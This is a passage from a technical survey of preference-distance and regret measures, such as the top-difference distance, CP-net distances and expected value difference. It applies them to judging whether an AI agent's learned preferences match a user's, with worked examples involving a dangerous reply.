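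These steep weights fix one fault of the plain count. When an agent moves the worst of 100 replies to the top, the Kendall distance is only 2% of its maximum, but the top-difference distance is about 50%. More generally, if two rankings have different favourites, their choices differ on every menu that contains both favourites, and those menus make up more than a quarter of the total. So if the choices differ on less than a quarter of menus, the agent and the user have the same favourite, and the user loses nothing when every option is available. The Kendall distance has no such threshold.

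The guarantee covers only the choice from the full set. An agent that agrees with the user except for swapping D and E has a distance of 2, but when only those two replies are available it gives her E, a loss of 107. With more replies, a swap at the bottom still affects only one menu, while the total number of menus roughly doubles with each reply added. A tiny distance is therefore compatible with a worst-case regret close to 1. Dangerous outcomes usually belong at the bottom of a person's ranking, where this distance gives disagreements the least weight.

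### The axioms

Nishimura and Ok derive the distance from four axioms. Like Kemeny, they require distances to add up along a line, but they define the line differently. One ordering turns into another through steps that each add or delete a single strict preference. A deletion of "a above b" counts as a step towards the target only if every item the target puts above b is already above b.

An example with three items shows why this restriction matters. Suppose one ordering contains only the judgement that a is better than b, and the other only that c is better than b. Deleting the first judgement leaves an ordering with no judgements. This empty ordering is not halfway between the original two, because both of them reject b when all three items are available, while the empty ordering allows it.

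Another axiom sets the size of each step. Deleting "a above b" makes b acceptable on any menu that contains a and b but nothing else ranked above b. Each further item that isn't ranked above b doubles the number of such menus, so it must also double the distance. The remaining axioms require that two orderings with the same strict preferences have distance zero, and that every item count equally. Only $D$ satisfies all four. Without the equal-treatment requirement, each item could have its own weight.

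The definition appears to require going through every menu, and 100 replies form about $10^{30}$ of them. Nishimura and Ok found a shortcut. For rankings without ties, let $b(x)$ be the number of items that both rankings place below $x$. Then

$$D = 2(2^n-1)-\sum_x 2^{\,b(x)+1}.$$

For Agent 2, $b$ is 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0 for replies A to E, so the sum is 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 32, and the distance is 62 − 32 = 30.

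### Ties and missing comparisons

An agent that is indifferent among all five replies could choose anything from any menu. Its distance from the user is 49, close to that of a complete reversal and well above Agent 2's 30. The formula compares sets of acceptable choices and doesn't account for how often the agent would choose E.

A missing comparison has the same effect as a tie, because in either case neither item rules out the other. So a person with no preferences is also 49 away from any agent that strictly ranks the five replies, whereas one of the Kendall measures for partial orders put her at distance zero from everyone.

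*Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (Nishimura and Ok, 2024) uses the distance to fill in missing comparisons by finding the complete ordering closest to an incomplete one. In one example, a person ranks three items but has not compared a fourth with any of them. The closest complete ordering puts the fourth item in a tie for first place, because nothing in her ranking rules out choosing it. This ordering is at distance 3, and every other way of placing the item is at distance 5 or more.

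That method is sensible for predicting which choices her stated preferences permit, but risky for completing a safety standard. If a user had ranked A to D and never considered E, it would place E in a tie for best.

### Weights on menus and items

Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024), in *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, add weights for the size of the menu and for the items themselves:

$$d(\sigma,\pi)=\sum_S \beta_{|S|}\;\mu\bigl(M(S,\sigma)\,\triangle\,M(S,\pi)\bigr).$$

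Here $\beta_k$ is the weight of a menu with $k$ items, and $\mu$ adds up the weights of the items on which the choices differ. Setting every weight to 1 gives $D$. If only two-item menus have weight and all items are weighted equally, the result is the Kendall tau distance up to a constant factor. The paper covers only rankings without ties.

Its axioms relax Kemeny's. For two rankings that disagree on more than one pair, distances need to add up through at least one ranking between them, not through all of them. That leaves room for swaps near the top to cost more. Two further conditions fix how the cost of a swap depends on places and items. The ratio between the costs of swapping at two different places must be the same for every pair of items, and the item weights must combine by addition. Swapping $i$ and $j$ at places $a$ and $a+1$ then costs $\phi_a(\mu_i+\mu_j)$, where

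$$\phi_a=\sum_{k=2}^{n}\beta_k\binom{n-a-1}{k-2}.$$

If no menu size has a negative weight, $\phi_a$ never increases as you move down the ranking, so no choice of menu sizes can make swapping D and E count for more than swapping A and B.

The item weights can make Agent 2's distance larger than Agent 1's. If E has weight $w$ and each good reply has weight 1, Agent 1 stays at 44 and Agent 2 moves to $15(1+w)$, which is larger once $w$ exceeds about 1.93. As with Kumar and Vassilvitskii's item weights, someone has to supply $w$. Additive weights also can't reproduce the user's utility gaps. The gap is 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, which forces weights of 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. D must then have weight 2 to match its gap of 3 from A, but this gives a penalty of 3 for swapping C and D, whose gap is only 1.

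### Combining several people's rankings

Sometimes the standard for an agent has to come from a group's rankings. A common method is to choose the ranking with the smallest total distance to the members' rankings, and Aveni and colleagues analyze this method for their distance. If at least half the members put the same option first, some ranking with the smallest total distance also puts it first. With equal item weights and some weight on pairs, if all members have the same top three options in any order, the group's ranking has the same top three.

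The Condorcet principle, which favours an option that beats every other in a majority vote between the two, holds only if menus of three or more options have no weight. Suppose five people rank three options X > Y > Z, four rank them Z > Y > X, and two rank them Y > Z > X. Y beats X by 6 to 5 and Z by 7 to 4. But if the three pairs and the full menu all count equally, X > Y > Z disagrees with people's choices 22 times and Y > Z > X disagrees 23 times, so X comes first. If only pairs count, Y > Z > X has fewer disagreements, 14 against 16. The result changes because only two people would choose Y from the full menu.

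As with the Kendall distance, finding the best group ranking is computationally hard, but a version of the footrule approximates it efficiently to within a factor of 2. That factor falls to 1.5 when all items have equal weight and all menus count equally.

### Adding the user's stakes

A natural way to weight a disagreement over choices is by how much worse the agent's choice is for the user than her own. Averaging this loss over the 26 menus gives 1.77 for Agent 1 and 63.04 for Agent 2, which reverses the top-difference distance's ranking. Agent 1 often chooses differently from the user, but she never loses more than 3 as a result. With Agent 2, she loses between 107 and 110 whenever E is available.

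This average extends the stakes-weighted pair count to larger menus. On pairs alone, the average losses are 1 and 43.4, the earlier totals of 10 and 434 divided by the ten pairs. Like the pair count, the average needs the user's utilities but only the agent's ranking.

The share of menus on which the choices differ puts a ceiling on the average loss, since the user can lose at most 110 on any single choice. For Agent 2 the ceiling is 15/26 of 110, or 63.5, and the actual average is almost as high. For Agent 1 it is 93.1, more than fifty times the actual average. A small share of disagreements therefore keeps average harm low, but a large share could reflect anything from harmless differences in taste to disastrous choices.

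These cases differ in their utilities. In the earlier variant where E is merely dull, the average losses would be 1.77 and 1.88, but both top-difference distances would be unchanged. Voting theorists lack the same information when they want to maximise people's welfare but have only their rankings. *Optimal Social Choice Functions* measures the possible loss of welfare as "distortion", which is how far the chosen option can fall short of the best one.

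### Which menus should count

Averaging over all menus equally assumes that they are equally likely. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, make this assumption explicit by defining the distance as the probability that two orderings disagree about the best option from a random menu. Each distribution over menus gives a different distance. They point out in *Assent-maximizing social choice* (2011) that Kemeny's rule for combining rankings corresponds to knowing in advance that exactly two options will be available.

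Changing the likely size of the menu does not help to identify the dangerous agent:

| Replies available | Menus | Agent 1 differs | Agent 2 differs | Agent 1 mean loss | Agent 2 mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | 43.4 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2.0 | 65.6 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.6 | 87.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 110.0 |

At every size, Agent 2 disagrees with the user no more often than Agent 1 does. Only the last row applies to an assistant that can always write any of the five replies. In that row the two agents are equally distant, and only the losses distinguish them.

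Lu and Boutilier, in *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, explain that a group would want a whole ranking and not just a winner because it may not know which options will be available. If each of $n$ options is independently unavailable with probability $p$, a particular menu of $k$ options has probability $p^{n-k}(1-p)^k$. With $p=0.1$, Agent 1 disagrees with the user 99.6% of the time and Agent 2 90% of the time.

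Independence is a doubtful assumption for dangerous options, because people often take steps to remove them. Suppose E is available with probability $q$, all menus with E are equally likely, and all menus without E are equally likely. Agent 2 disagrees with the user more often than Agent 1 only if $q$ is above 79%, but its expected loss is higher whenever $q$ is above 1.9%. Below 1.9%, Agent 1's small, frequent losses add up to more, so Agent 2 is the better assistant on average.

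So even with the right utilities, the accuracy of the average depends on how well we estimate how often E comes up. Logs of past use may give a poor estimate, because an agent that gains new tools or permissions also gains options. If a filter has limited E to one menu in a hundred, the expected loss is about 2.1 for Agent 1 and 1.1 for Agent 2. If the filter then fails and E is always available, Agent 1's expected loss falls to 1.5 and Agent 2's rises to 109.

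## CP-net distances: comparing conditional preferences over many features

Replies that vary in twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether they are short, friendly or safe, come in more than a million forms, too many for a person to rank one by one. People usually state preferences over such large sets one feature at a time, often with conditions, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal is meat. In *CP-nets*, Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) developed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to represent such statements. Measuring the distance between two CP-nets therefore means comparing two enormous orderings using a short description of each.

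### How a CP-net orders outcomes

A CP-net has a node for each feature. An arrow from the main dish to the wine means that the preferred wine depends on the dish, and the dish is called a parent of the wine. Each feature has a table with one row for every combination of its parents' values, and each row ranks the feature's own values by preference, all else being equal.

Suppose a diner prefers meat to fish, and wants red wine with meat but white with fish. Changing one feature to a less preferred value is a worsening flip, and one outcome is better than another if a chain of worsening flips leads from it to the other. For this diner, a single chain covers all four meals:

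meat with red → meat with white → fish with white → fish with red.

So the CP-net implies that she prefers meat with the wrong wine to fish with the right one, although she never compared the two. A diner who prefers meat to fish and always prefers red wine to white has a CP-net with no arrows. No chain connects meat with white to fish with red in either direction, so the two meals are incomparable. As long as its arrows form no loops, a CP-net gives a partial order.

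The best outcome in a loop-free CP-net is easy to find by starting with the features that have no parents, giving each its preferred value, and working down the arrows. Deciding whether one arbitrary outcome beats another can be much harder, because it requires searching for a chain of flips. Yaman and desJardins (2012), in *More-or-Less CP-Networks*, note that the problem is NP-complete even for some restricted networks of yes-or-no features.

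The underlying order grows exponentially with the number of features, since $m$ binary features produce $2^m$ outcomes and $2^{m-1}(2^m-1)$ pairs of outcomes. Twenty independent binary features need twenty table rows but produce 1,048,576 outcomes and about 550 billion pairs. The tables stay short only if features have few parents, because a feature with $k$ binary parents needs $2^k$ rows.

### The exact distance and its cost

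Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, define the true distance between two CP-nets as the Kendall tau distance between their partial orders, with a penalty $p$ for each pair that one CP-net orders and the other leaves incomparable. They divide the total by the number of pairs that at least one of the CP-nets orders.

They also state that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether this distance is zero unless P = NP. Their proof relies on an earlier result that checking whether two CP-nets induce the same order is NP-complete. But this hardness result can't apply to the CP-nets in the rest of their paper, which have no loops and no redundant arrows. As they note, two such CP-nets are at distance zero only if their graphs and tables match, and a program can check that quickly. It is a conjecture that distances above zero are hard to compute, but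 a plausible one, because comparing individual outcomes is difficult.

### O-CPD: turning both orders into complete rankings

Loreggia and co-authors propose two approximations that work directly from the tables. O-CPD requires the two CP-nets to be O-legal, which means that some order $O$ of the features puts parents before their children in both. For each CP-net, it ranks outcomes by the first feature in $O$, breaks ties by the second, and so on, using the tables at each step. The distance is the share of outcome pairs that are ranked in opposite orders.

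There is no need to write out the rankings. Give each feature the same parents in both CP-nets by copying rows where necessary, so that the diner who always wants red has one row for meat and an identical row for fish. Then

$$\text{O-CPD}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{j} 2^{\,f_j+(m-1)-|Pa_j|}}{2^{m-1}(2^m-1)},$$

where the sum runs over the table rows that differ, $f_j$ is the number of features that come after row $j$'s feature in $O$, and $|Pa_j|$ is the number of its parents. The exponent comes from counting swaps. A differing row exchanges two neighbouring blocks of $2^{f_j}$ outcomes, which inverts $2^{f_j}\times 2^{f_j}$ pairs, and it does so once for each of the $2^{m-1-f_j-|Pa_j|}$ settings of the earlier features that fit the row. The two diners differ only on the row for fish, so their distance is 1/6.

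### I-CPD: dropping the shared order

Two people may not have any order of features in common. One might choose the wine to suit the dish and the other the dish to suit the wine. I-CPD covers such cases by counting how many features depend directly on the one in question, $|Succ|$, instead of how many come after it:

$$\text{I-CPD}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{j} 2^{\,m-1-|Pa_j|+|Succ_j|}}{\sum_{X} 2^{\,m-1-|Pa_X|+|Succ_X|}}.$$

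The denominator has one term per feature $X$, so the distance can exceed 1, which should be its maximum, when features have parents. If another diner reverses every one of the first diner's preferences, the numerator is 6 and the denominator is 5, so the distance is 1.2. The intended denominator presumably has one term per table row, which gives 6/6.

Even with that correction, I-CPD violates the triangle inequality, so it is not a metric. Loreggia and co-authors state that it is one but omit the proof. Three diners who all prefer meat to fish provide a counterexample. One always wants red wine, one matches the wine to the dish, and one always wants white. The matching diner is at distance 1/6 from each of the others, but those two are 1/2 apart, which is more than 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. (With the printed denominator, the distance is 1/2 and the sum is 2/5.) The inequality fails because the denominator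 depends on the arrows in the two CP-nets being compared. Error bounds obtained through a proxy are therefore unreliable with I-CPD. O-CPD doesn't have this problem because its denominator is fixed for a given number of features.

### Putting safety last

Suppose an assistant's replies have three independent features: tone, length and safety. The user prefers friendly to formal, short to long, and safe to dangerous. There are eight possible replies and 28 pairs of replies.

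If an agent reverses her preference on one feature, O-CPD depends on where that feature comes in $O$. Reversing the first feature inverts 16 of the 28 pairs, giving a distance of 0.57. Reversing the middle one gives 8/28, or 0.29, and reversing the last gives 4/28, or 0.14. Because the features are independent, $O$ can list them in any order, and the user's CP-net provides no basis for choosing one. If the order is tone, length, then safety, an agent that prefers dangerous replies is at distance 0.14, while one that prefers a formal tone is at 0.57.

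Now compare two agents modelled on the earlier pair. Agent 1 reverses tone and length but keeps safety, and Agent 2 reverses only safety.

| Measure | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Kendall distance, $p=0.5$ | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| I-CPD | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| O-CPD, safety last | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| O-CPD, safety first | 0.43 | 0.57 |

Suppose the right tone and the right length are each worth 1 point to the user and safety is worth 100. If each agent gives its favourite reply, the user loses 2 of a possible 102 points with Agent 1 and 100 with Agent 2. Only O-CPD with safety first rates Agent 2 as farther from the user than Agent 1. The exact Kendall distance and I-CPD treat all three features alike, so they rate an agent that reverses safety the same as one that reverses tone.

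These measures ignore how much each feature matters because the CP-net doesn't record it. The user would surely accept a long, formal reply to avoid a dangerous one, but her CP-net leaves a safe, long, formal reply and a dangerous, short, friendly one incomparable. The dictionary ranking must order them, and if safety comes last in $O$, it ranks the dangerous reply higher. Choosing $O$ therefore means deciding which features she would sacrifice for which.

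With many features, most of the ranking can depend on that decision. Nine independent binary features give 130,816 pairs of outcomes. The CP-net orders only 19,171 of them, about 15%, and the dictionary ranking orders the rest.

### How well the approximations perform

Loreggia and co-authors generated 1,000 random CP-nets for each size from two to nine features and compared the approximations with the exact Kendall distance, with $p$ set to 0.5. They mainly tested how well each approximation identifies which of two CP-nets is closer to a third. Among O-legal CP-nets, O-CPD was wrong about 9% of the time and I-CPD about 13%, with little change as the number of features grew. Both did better than simple baselines that count differing table rows. At nine features, the exact distance took about 33 seconds per pair and the approximations 27 milliseconds.

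For CP-nets with no shared order, I-CPD's mean percentage error settled at about 7%. But overestimates and underestimates cancel out in the error formula as written, so the typical error on a single pair may be larger.

In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the exact distance between two CP-nets from their graphs and tables. For each size from three to seven features, they generated 1,000 random CP-nets and trained the network on pairs labelled with the true Kendall distance. At seven features, the network's mean absolute error was about 0.025, against 0.037 for I-CPD, and it ran more than thirty times as fast.

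It was nevertheless worse at judging which of two CP-nets is closer to a third. In a follow-up, *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues found that it was correct about 85% of the time with seven features, compared with 89.9% for I-CPD. They suspect that the direction of the errors is the cause. A method that overestimates both distances by a similar amount still ranks them correctly, but small errors in opposite directions can reverse a close comparison. This weakness matters because the follow-up treats the comparison as the task that a value-alignment system needs to perform.

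The training data also has few examples of small distances, where accuracy would matter most, since an assistant trained to please a particular person should have preferences close to hers. Distances between random CP-nets cluster in the middle of the range, and each CP-net has only one other at distance 1 and none but itself at distance 0. The researchers tried discarding some of the data to even out the distances, but the average error for three features rose from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals, each a tenth wide.

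Scaling up would also be difficult. Labelling a training pair requires the exact distance, which takes exponential time, and the network's input includes a grid of $m \times 2^{m-1}$ cells for the tables. The grid has 448 cells at seven features and over ten million at twenty, even if the twenty-feature CP-net has only twenty rows.

### Comparing preferences with ethical priorities

The main proposed use of these distances in AI is to compare a person's preferences with ethical priorities that are also written as a CP-net. One of the researchers' examples is a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and wouldn't mind running over certain small animals. Rossi and Loreggia (2019) point out in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* that keeping the two in separate CP-nets also lets different people supply them.

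In the procedure Rossi and Mattei (2018) describe in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, the system first measures the distance between the two CP-nets. If it is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise it works through the person's preference ordering until it finds an acceptable compromise, using a separate threshold on the distance between decisions. Loreggia (2018), in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, reports experiments in which conforming to the ethical principles did not significantly reduce the quality of decisions by the person's own standard. The experiments don't show how often an unethical decision gets through.

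The threshold on the CP-nets is the weak point. If the driver has preferences over ten independent features, such as the route, the radio and the cabin temperature, and agrees with the ethical CP-net on everything except braking for animals, I-CPD is 0.1. O-CPD is 0.50 if braking comes first in $O$, 0.25 if second, and 0.001 if last. With a threshold of 0.2, the system would follow all her preferences, including the one about animals, unless it used O-CPD with braking in one of the first two places. Adding more harmless features on which she agrees would lower her I-CPD further.

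The same threshold also flags harmless people. Both formulas need a complete table for every feature, so the ethical CP-net must include a preference even for the radio. A driver who always brakes but differs from the ethical CP-net on the other nine features has an I-CPD of 0.9, so the system would start looking for a compromise on harmless preferences such as her taste in music.

A threshold is also hard to reconcile with the principle behind the proposal. Loreggia and co-authors write that priorities such as ethical principles should override a person's preferences when the two conflict. If any conflict justifies an override, the threshold has to be zero, and the size of the distance no longer matters.

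If the critical feature comes first in $O$, O-CPD exceeds 0.5 exactly when the two CP-nets disagree about that feature. Such a disagreement adds $2^{m-1}/(2^m-1)$ to the distance, just over half, while disagreements about all the other features can add only just under half in total. The test works for only one critical feature, because a disagreement about the second feature in $O$ adds about a quarter.

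The test also fails for conditional disagreements. In the three-feature assistant example, suppose an agent prefers safe replies except when the reply is friendly and short. Safety now has tone and length as parents, so it must come last in $O$. Only one of safety's four rows differs from the user's, and O-CPD is 1/28, or 0.04. But the agent's favourite reply is friendly, short and dangerous, so the user loses 100 of the possible 102. With ten features, if safety depends on the other nine and one row differs, the distance is 1/523,776, and the agent's favourite can still be dangerous. No positive threshold rules this out for every number of features.

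The threshold on decisions may have the same fault, depending on how the system measures the distance between two decisions. If it counts the features on which they differ, a drive that hits an animal is as close to the ethical ideal as a drive with the wrong radio station.

A simpler method doesn't use distances. The procedure for finding the best outcome also works when some features are fixed in advance, and it takes time proportional to the number of features. A system could fix braking at "yes" and then choose everything else to suit the driver. Someone still has to decide which features to fix and when to make exceptions, perhaps if braking would cause a pile-up, but they judge the stakes directly instead of relying on the order of the features.

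### Combining CP-nets by counting swaps

Distances between CP-nets can also help combine several people's preferences. Loreggia and co-authors relate O-CPD to a form of voting in which people choose the value of one feature at a time by plurality. The winner is the same as if everyone shared the single CP-net with the smallest total O-CPD to their actual CP-nets.

Later work on aggregation has moved away from counting all pairs. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2024) counts only disagreements about swaps, which are pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. A CP-net with complete tables orders every swap, so no incomparable pairs need a penalty, and a program can look up the order of each swap in one table row. It can also combine the tables one feature at a time.

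Finding the best compromise can still be infeasible, because the compromise may be very large. In one family of cases, each person's preference about a feature depends on a different parent feature. With ten people, the individual tables have twenty rows in total, but the best combined table has 1,024. If the number of people is fixed, an optimal table takes linear time to compute.

Choosing the best of the individual tables always gives less than twice the minimum number of disagreements. Ali and co-authors show that this factor falls to 4/3 when the inputs have a certain symmetry. They also give an efficient algorithm that never does worse than this simple method. In one family of cases, their algorithm finds the minimum, while the simple method comes arbitrarily close to twice the minimum.

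Swaps are also natural to weight by their stakes, because each one isolates the effect of a single feature. The three-feature assistant has twelve swaps, four for each feature. Without weights, Agent 1 is wrong about eight of them and Agent 2 about four. If we weight each swap by what it is worth to the user, the total weight is 408. The swaps Agent 1 gets wrong make up 8/408 of it, or 2%, and those Agent 2 gets wrong make up 400/408, or 98%. These fractions equal the normalised regrets from each agent's favourite reply. They match whenever the features are independent in both CP-nets and the user's utilities add up across features.

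It breaks down when preferences are conditional. The agent that wants danger only in short, friendly replies gets one swap wrong, so it scores 100/408, or 25%, but its favourite reply has a normalised regret of 98%. To find that loss, we have to look at what the agent would choose.

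## Regret measured by training a policy and scoring it

The most direct way to find out what an agent would choose is to train a policy on the learned reward function and let it act. Researchers then score the results by the true reward function. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method (a rollout is a recorded run of a policy). It goes back to the earliest work on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward function from her behaviour.

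The five-reply example needs no training, because each agent gives its favourite reply. As before, the user loses 3 of a possible 110 (2.7%) with Agent 1 and all 110 with Agent 2. Unlike the unweighted distances between rankings, this measure identifies Agent 2 as the dangerous one. It uses all of the user's utilities but only each agent's top choice.

### Expected value difference

The usual name for the loss is expected value difference. In the notation used so far, Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

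$$\mathrm{EVD}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_1(\pi')-J_1(\pi),$$

where $J_1$ is value by the person's reward function and $\pi$ is the policy under evaluation. It is still in regular use. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared several learning methods on a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects, where 30% of the agent's actions are random. They computed the best policy for each learned reward function and measured how much value it lost under the true one.

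Unlike normalised regret, expected value difference depends on the arbitrary unit of the true rewards. Brown and Niekum fix the unit by treating the reward as a weighted sum of features and requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1.

### From weak measures to strong ones

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a version for an observer who revises her guess as she watches someone learn. If $a_t$ is the best action according to guess $R_t$, and $R^*$ is the true reward function, the best-response distance in the stateless case is

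$$D_{\mathrm{BR}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_a R^*(a)-R^*(a_t)\Bigr).$$

With a single guess, this is the expected value difference, so the two agents again score 3 and 110. It is the weakest of their measures because the guess only has to identify the best action.

A stronger measure compares noisy choices. A Boltzmann policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R(a)}$, so better actions are more likely and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two such policies,

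$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)},$$

is zero only if they are identical. If $p$ is the agent's policy, $q$ is the user's and $\beta=1$, the divergence is 2.0 for Agent 1 and 69.6 for Agent 2. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 2.0 and 1.0, which makes the dangerous agent the closer one. The user's own noisy policy almost never gives E, so in that direction a disagreement about E hardly counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the direction that penalises the agent for actions that are bad by the true standard.

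They also prove that a small divergence implies a small best-response distance. With $m$ actions and $\delta=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, their proof limits the loss from one choice to

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1+m\delta}{1-m\delta}.$$

For the five replies, a divergence of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.74. The gap between A and B is 1, which exceeds that limit, so an agent with this divergence from the user must choose A. Once the divergence reaches 0.08, the formula gives no limit.

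The strongest measures compare the reward numbers themselves, after shifting each list to the same total. The largest difference on any one reply is 3 for Agent 1 and 88.8 for Agent 2. But an agent whose utilities are double the user's would score 86.8, even though it would agree with her about every choice and gamble. The unit of utility does matter in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, where it determines how often a noisy chooser makes mistakes. When used to measure harm, though, a stronger measure can count differences that don't affect the user.

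It can also require information that behaviour doesn't contain. Someone who always orders the same dish may love it or may not care what she eats. Their impossibility proof for the strong measures is based on this ambiguity. They concede, however, that knowing only the best action may not be very useful in practice.

### Limiting how far the policy can move

Developers of language models usually start from an existing model and change it by a limited amount, so the best and worst conceivable policies may be poor reference points. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, therefore define regret among policies within a given divergence $\lambda$ of the starting policy $\pi_0$:

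$$\frac{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_\lambda}J_1(\pi')-J_1(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_\lambda}J_1(\pi')-\min_{\pi'\in\Pi_\lambda}J_1(\pi')},\qquad \Pi_\lambda=\{\pi':\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_0)\le\lambda\}.$$

Suppose the starting assistant gives E 1% of the time and each good reply 24.75% of the time, and the limit is 1. Agent 2's best policy then gives A about 69% of the time and E about 16%, for a regret of 0.44. Agent 1's best policy mostly gives D, for a regret of 0.07. If the limit rises to 4.6, Agent 2's best policy can give E every time, and its regret reaches 1. If the starting assistant never gives E, Agent 2's policy can't give it under any finite limit, and its regret is zero. Regret therefore depends on the starting assistant and the amount of training as well as on the agent's preferences.

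This regret is hard to compute, because nobody knows the best policy within the limit and training to an exact divergence is difficult. Wen and colleagues substitute a ratio that they call the normalised drop ratio:

$$\frac{J_1(\pi)-J_1(\pi_0)}{J_1(\pi^*)-J_1(\pi_0)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the result of training on the true reward function with the same settings. Despite the name, a score of 1 means that nothing was lost, and a negative score means that training made the model worse than it was at the start. In the example with a limit of 1, Agent 1 scores −0.12 and Agent 2 scores −6.1. For their language-model experiments, Wen and colleagues had to use another reward model as the true standard.

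A penalty on divergence can replace the fixed limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the true reward, which gives a second optimum to measure regret against. The choice of divergence also matters because small changes in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that a chi-squared penalty on the states and actions an agent visits preserved the true reward better than the standard penalty on its action probabilities.

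### Objections to training a policy

This method requires training a policy for every candidate reward function, which often takes a lot of time and computation. But a computer can solve a small grid exactly, and for a language model, picking the highest-scoring of several sampled replies can stand in for training. In long simulations or on physical robots, the method may be practical only for a few finalists.

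A policy may also score badly because training failed, even if the reward function was right. Gleave and colleagues trained policies to steer a point around a wall in a simulated maze. When they moved the wall, policies trained on the true reward function scored −6.59 on average over nine runs. Policies trained on a reward function learned from preference comparisons scored better, at −5.04. No policy can beat the true optimum, so the measured regret of −1.55 must come from imperfect training or chance. Wen and colleagues train a control policy on the true reward function with the same settings. This removes some of the error, but it can't remove all of it because one reward function may be easier to optimise than another.

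A good score can also mislead. Some methods train a policy and a reward function together, and in the maze two such policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as policies trained on the true reward function (−5.19). But new policies that Gleave and colleagues trained from scratch on the same two reward functions scored −27.3 and −30.7. The reward functions were adequate along the routes the original policies took but wrong elsewhere.

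Regret also depends on the environment. In a small grid world from the same paper, two reward functions have the same best route, along the edge of a cliff, as long as every step goes where the agent intends. If the ground is slippery, one of them makes it worth accepting a small penalty to walk further from the edge. A test on firm ground wouldn't distinguish them. In an extreme case, where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy earns the same return and regret is always zero.

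Researchers often respond by testing in new environments. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) measured expected value difference in a new world without demonstrations, and Rusu and colleagues used four held-out grids. These grids were the same size and had the same number of objects, but in different places, so good results on them are evidence only about new layouts and not about different kinds of situation.

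Low regret can be falsely reassuring even without a training error. In the earlier example from Gleave and colleagues, the agent that learned the order A, C, B instead of A, B, C has no regret until A becomes unreachable. With the five replies, an agent with the order A, E, B, C, D likewise has no regret while it can give the user her favourite, A. Without A, it gives her E, and she loses 109.

Scoring the agent on smaller menus would expose the error. This agent's average loss over all 26 menus of at least two replies is 29.2. Testing every menu is feasible with five replies, but a designer can't remove every combination of options from a realistic environment, and may not think of removing the one that matters.

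### Whether regret is harm

Measuring regret exactly requires the true utility function, which nobody has for a real person. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses a set of possible reward functions instead. It finds each policy's largest regret over the set and chooses the policy with the smallest one, a criterion that the statistician Leonard Savage suggested but did not endorse. Suppose we know the user's utilities for the good replies, but know only that E is between −100 and 6. Agent 1's regret is 3 in every case, while Agent 2's ranges from 4 to 110. We can therefore prefer Agent 1 without knowing how bad E is, provided that the set includes the user's true utility function.

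Regret is also asymmetric. Agent 2 loses 25% by its own utilities (1 of a possible 4) when the user's favourite is chosen, but the user loses 100% when Agent 2's favourite is chosen. Regret also violates the triangle inequality. If a proxy values A at 10, E at 9.99 and the other replies at less, the user loses nothing by following the proxy, and Agent 2's choice loses only 0.01 by the proxy's utilities, yet the user loses 110 by following Agent 2. A policy can therefore have low regret under a good proxy and still have high regret for the user.

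Regret compares a user's outcome with the best possible one, whereas harm usually means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the user would have got C from a human assistant, an AI that gives her B has a regret of 1 but makes her better off. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) offers a version of regret that compares a policy with the demonstrator's performance instead of the optimum. This version is closer to the ordinary idea of harm, but the standard is low if the demonstrator is careless.

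A policy's value is an average over chance and starting situations, and evaluators often average over people too. For one user, the average can be justified if her utilities come from her choices among gambles. Given the numbers in the table, she would accept up to a 2.7% risk of E to get A instead of D.

That justification doesn't extend to a group. If an assistant gives A to 999 users and E to one, the mean normalised regret is 0.001, compared with 0.027 if everyone gets D. The first assistant scores far better, but one person bears the entire loss. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that setting one person's loss against other people's gains needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot provide.

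### Average, worst case and tail

Brown and Niekum address the problem of an unknown reward function, using the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Their method samples many reward functions that fit the demonstrations and computes the expected value difference under each. It reports a high percentile of the results as a bound, with a margin for sampling error. If the bound is too high, the robot can request more demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the same kind of bound to a normalised version of the difference.

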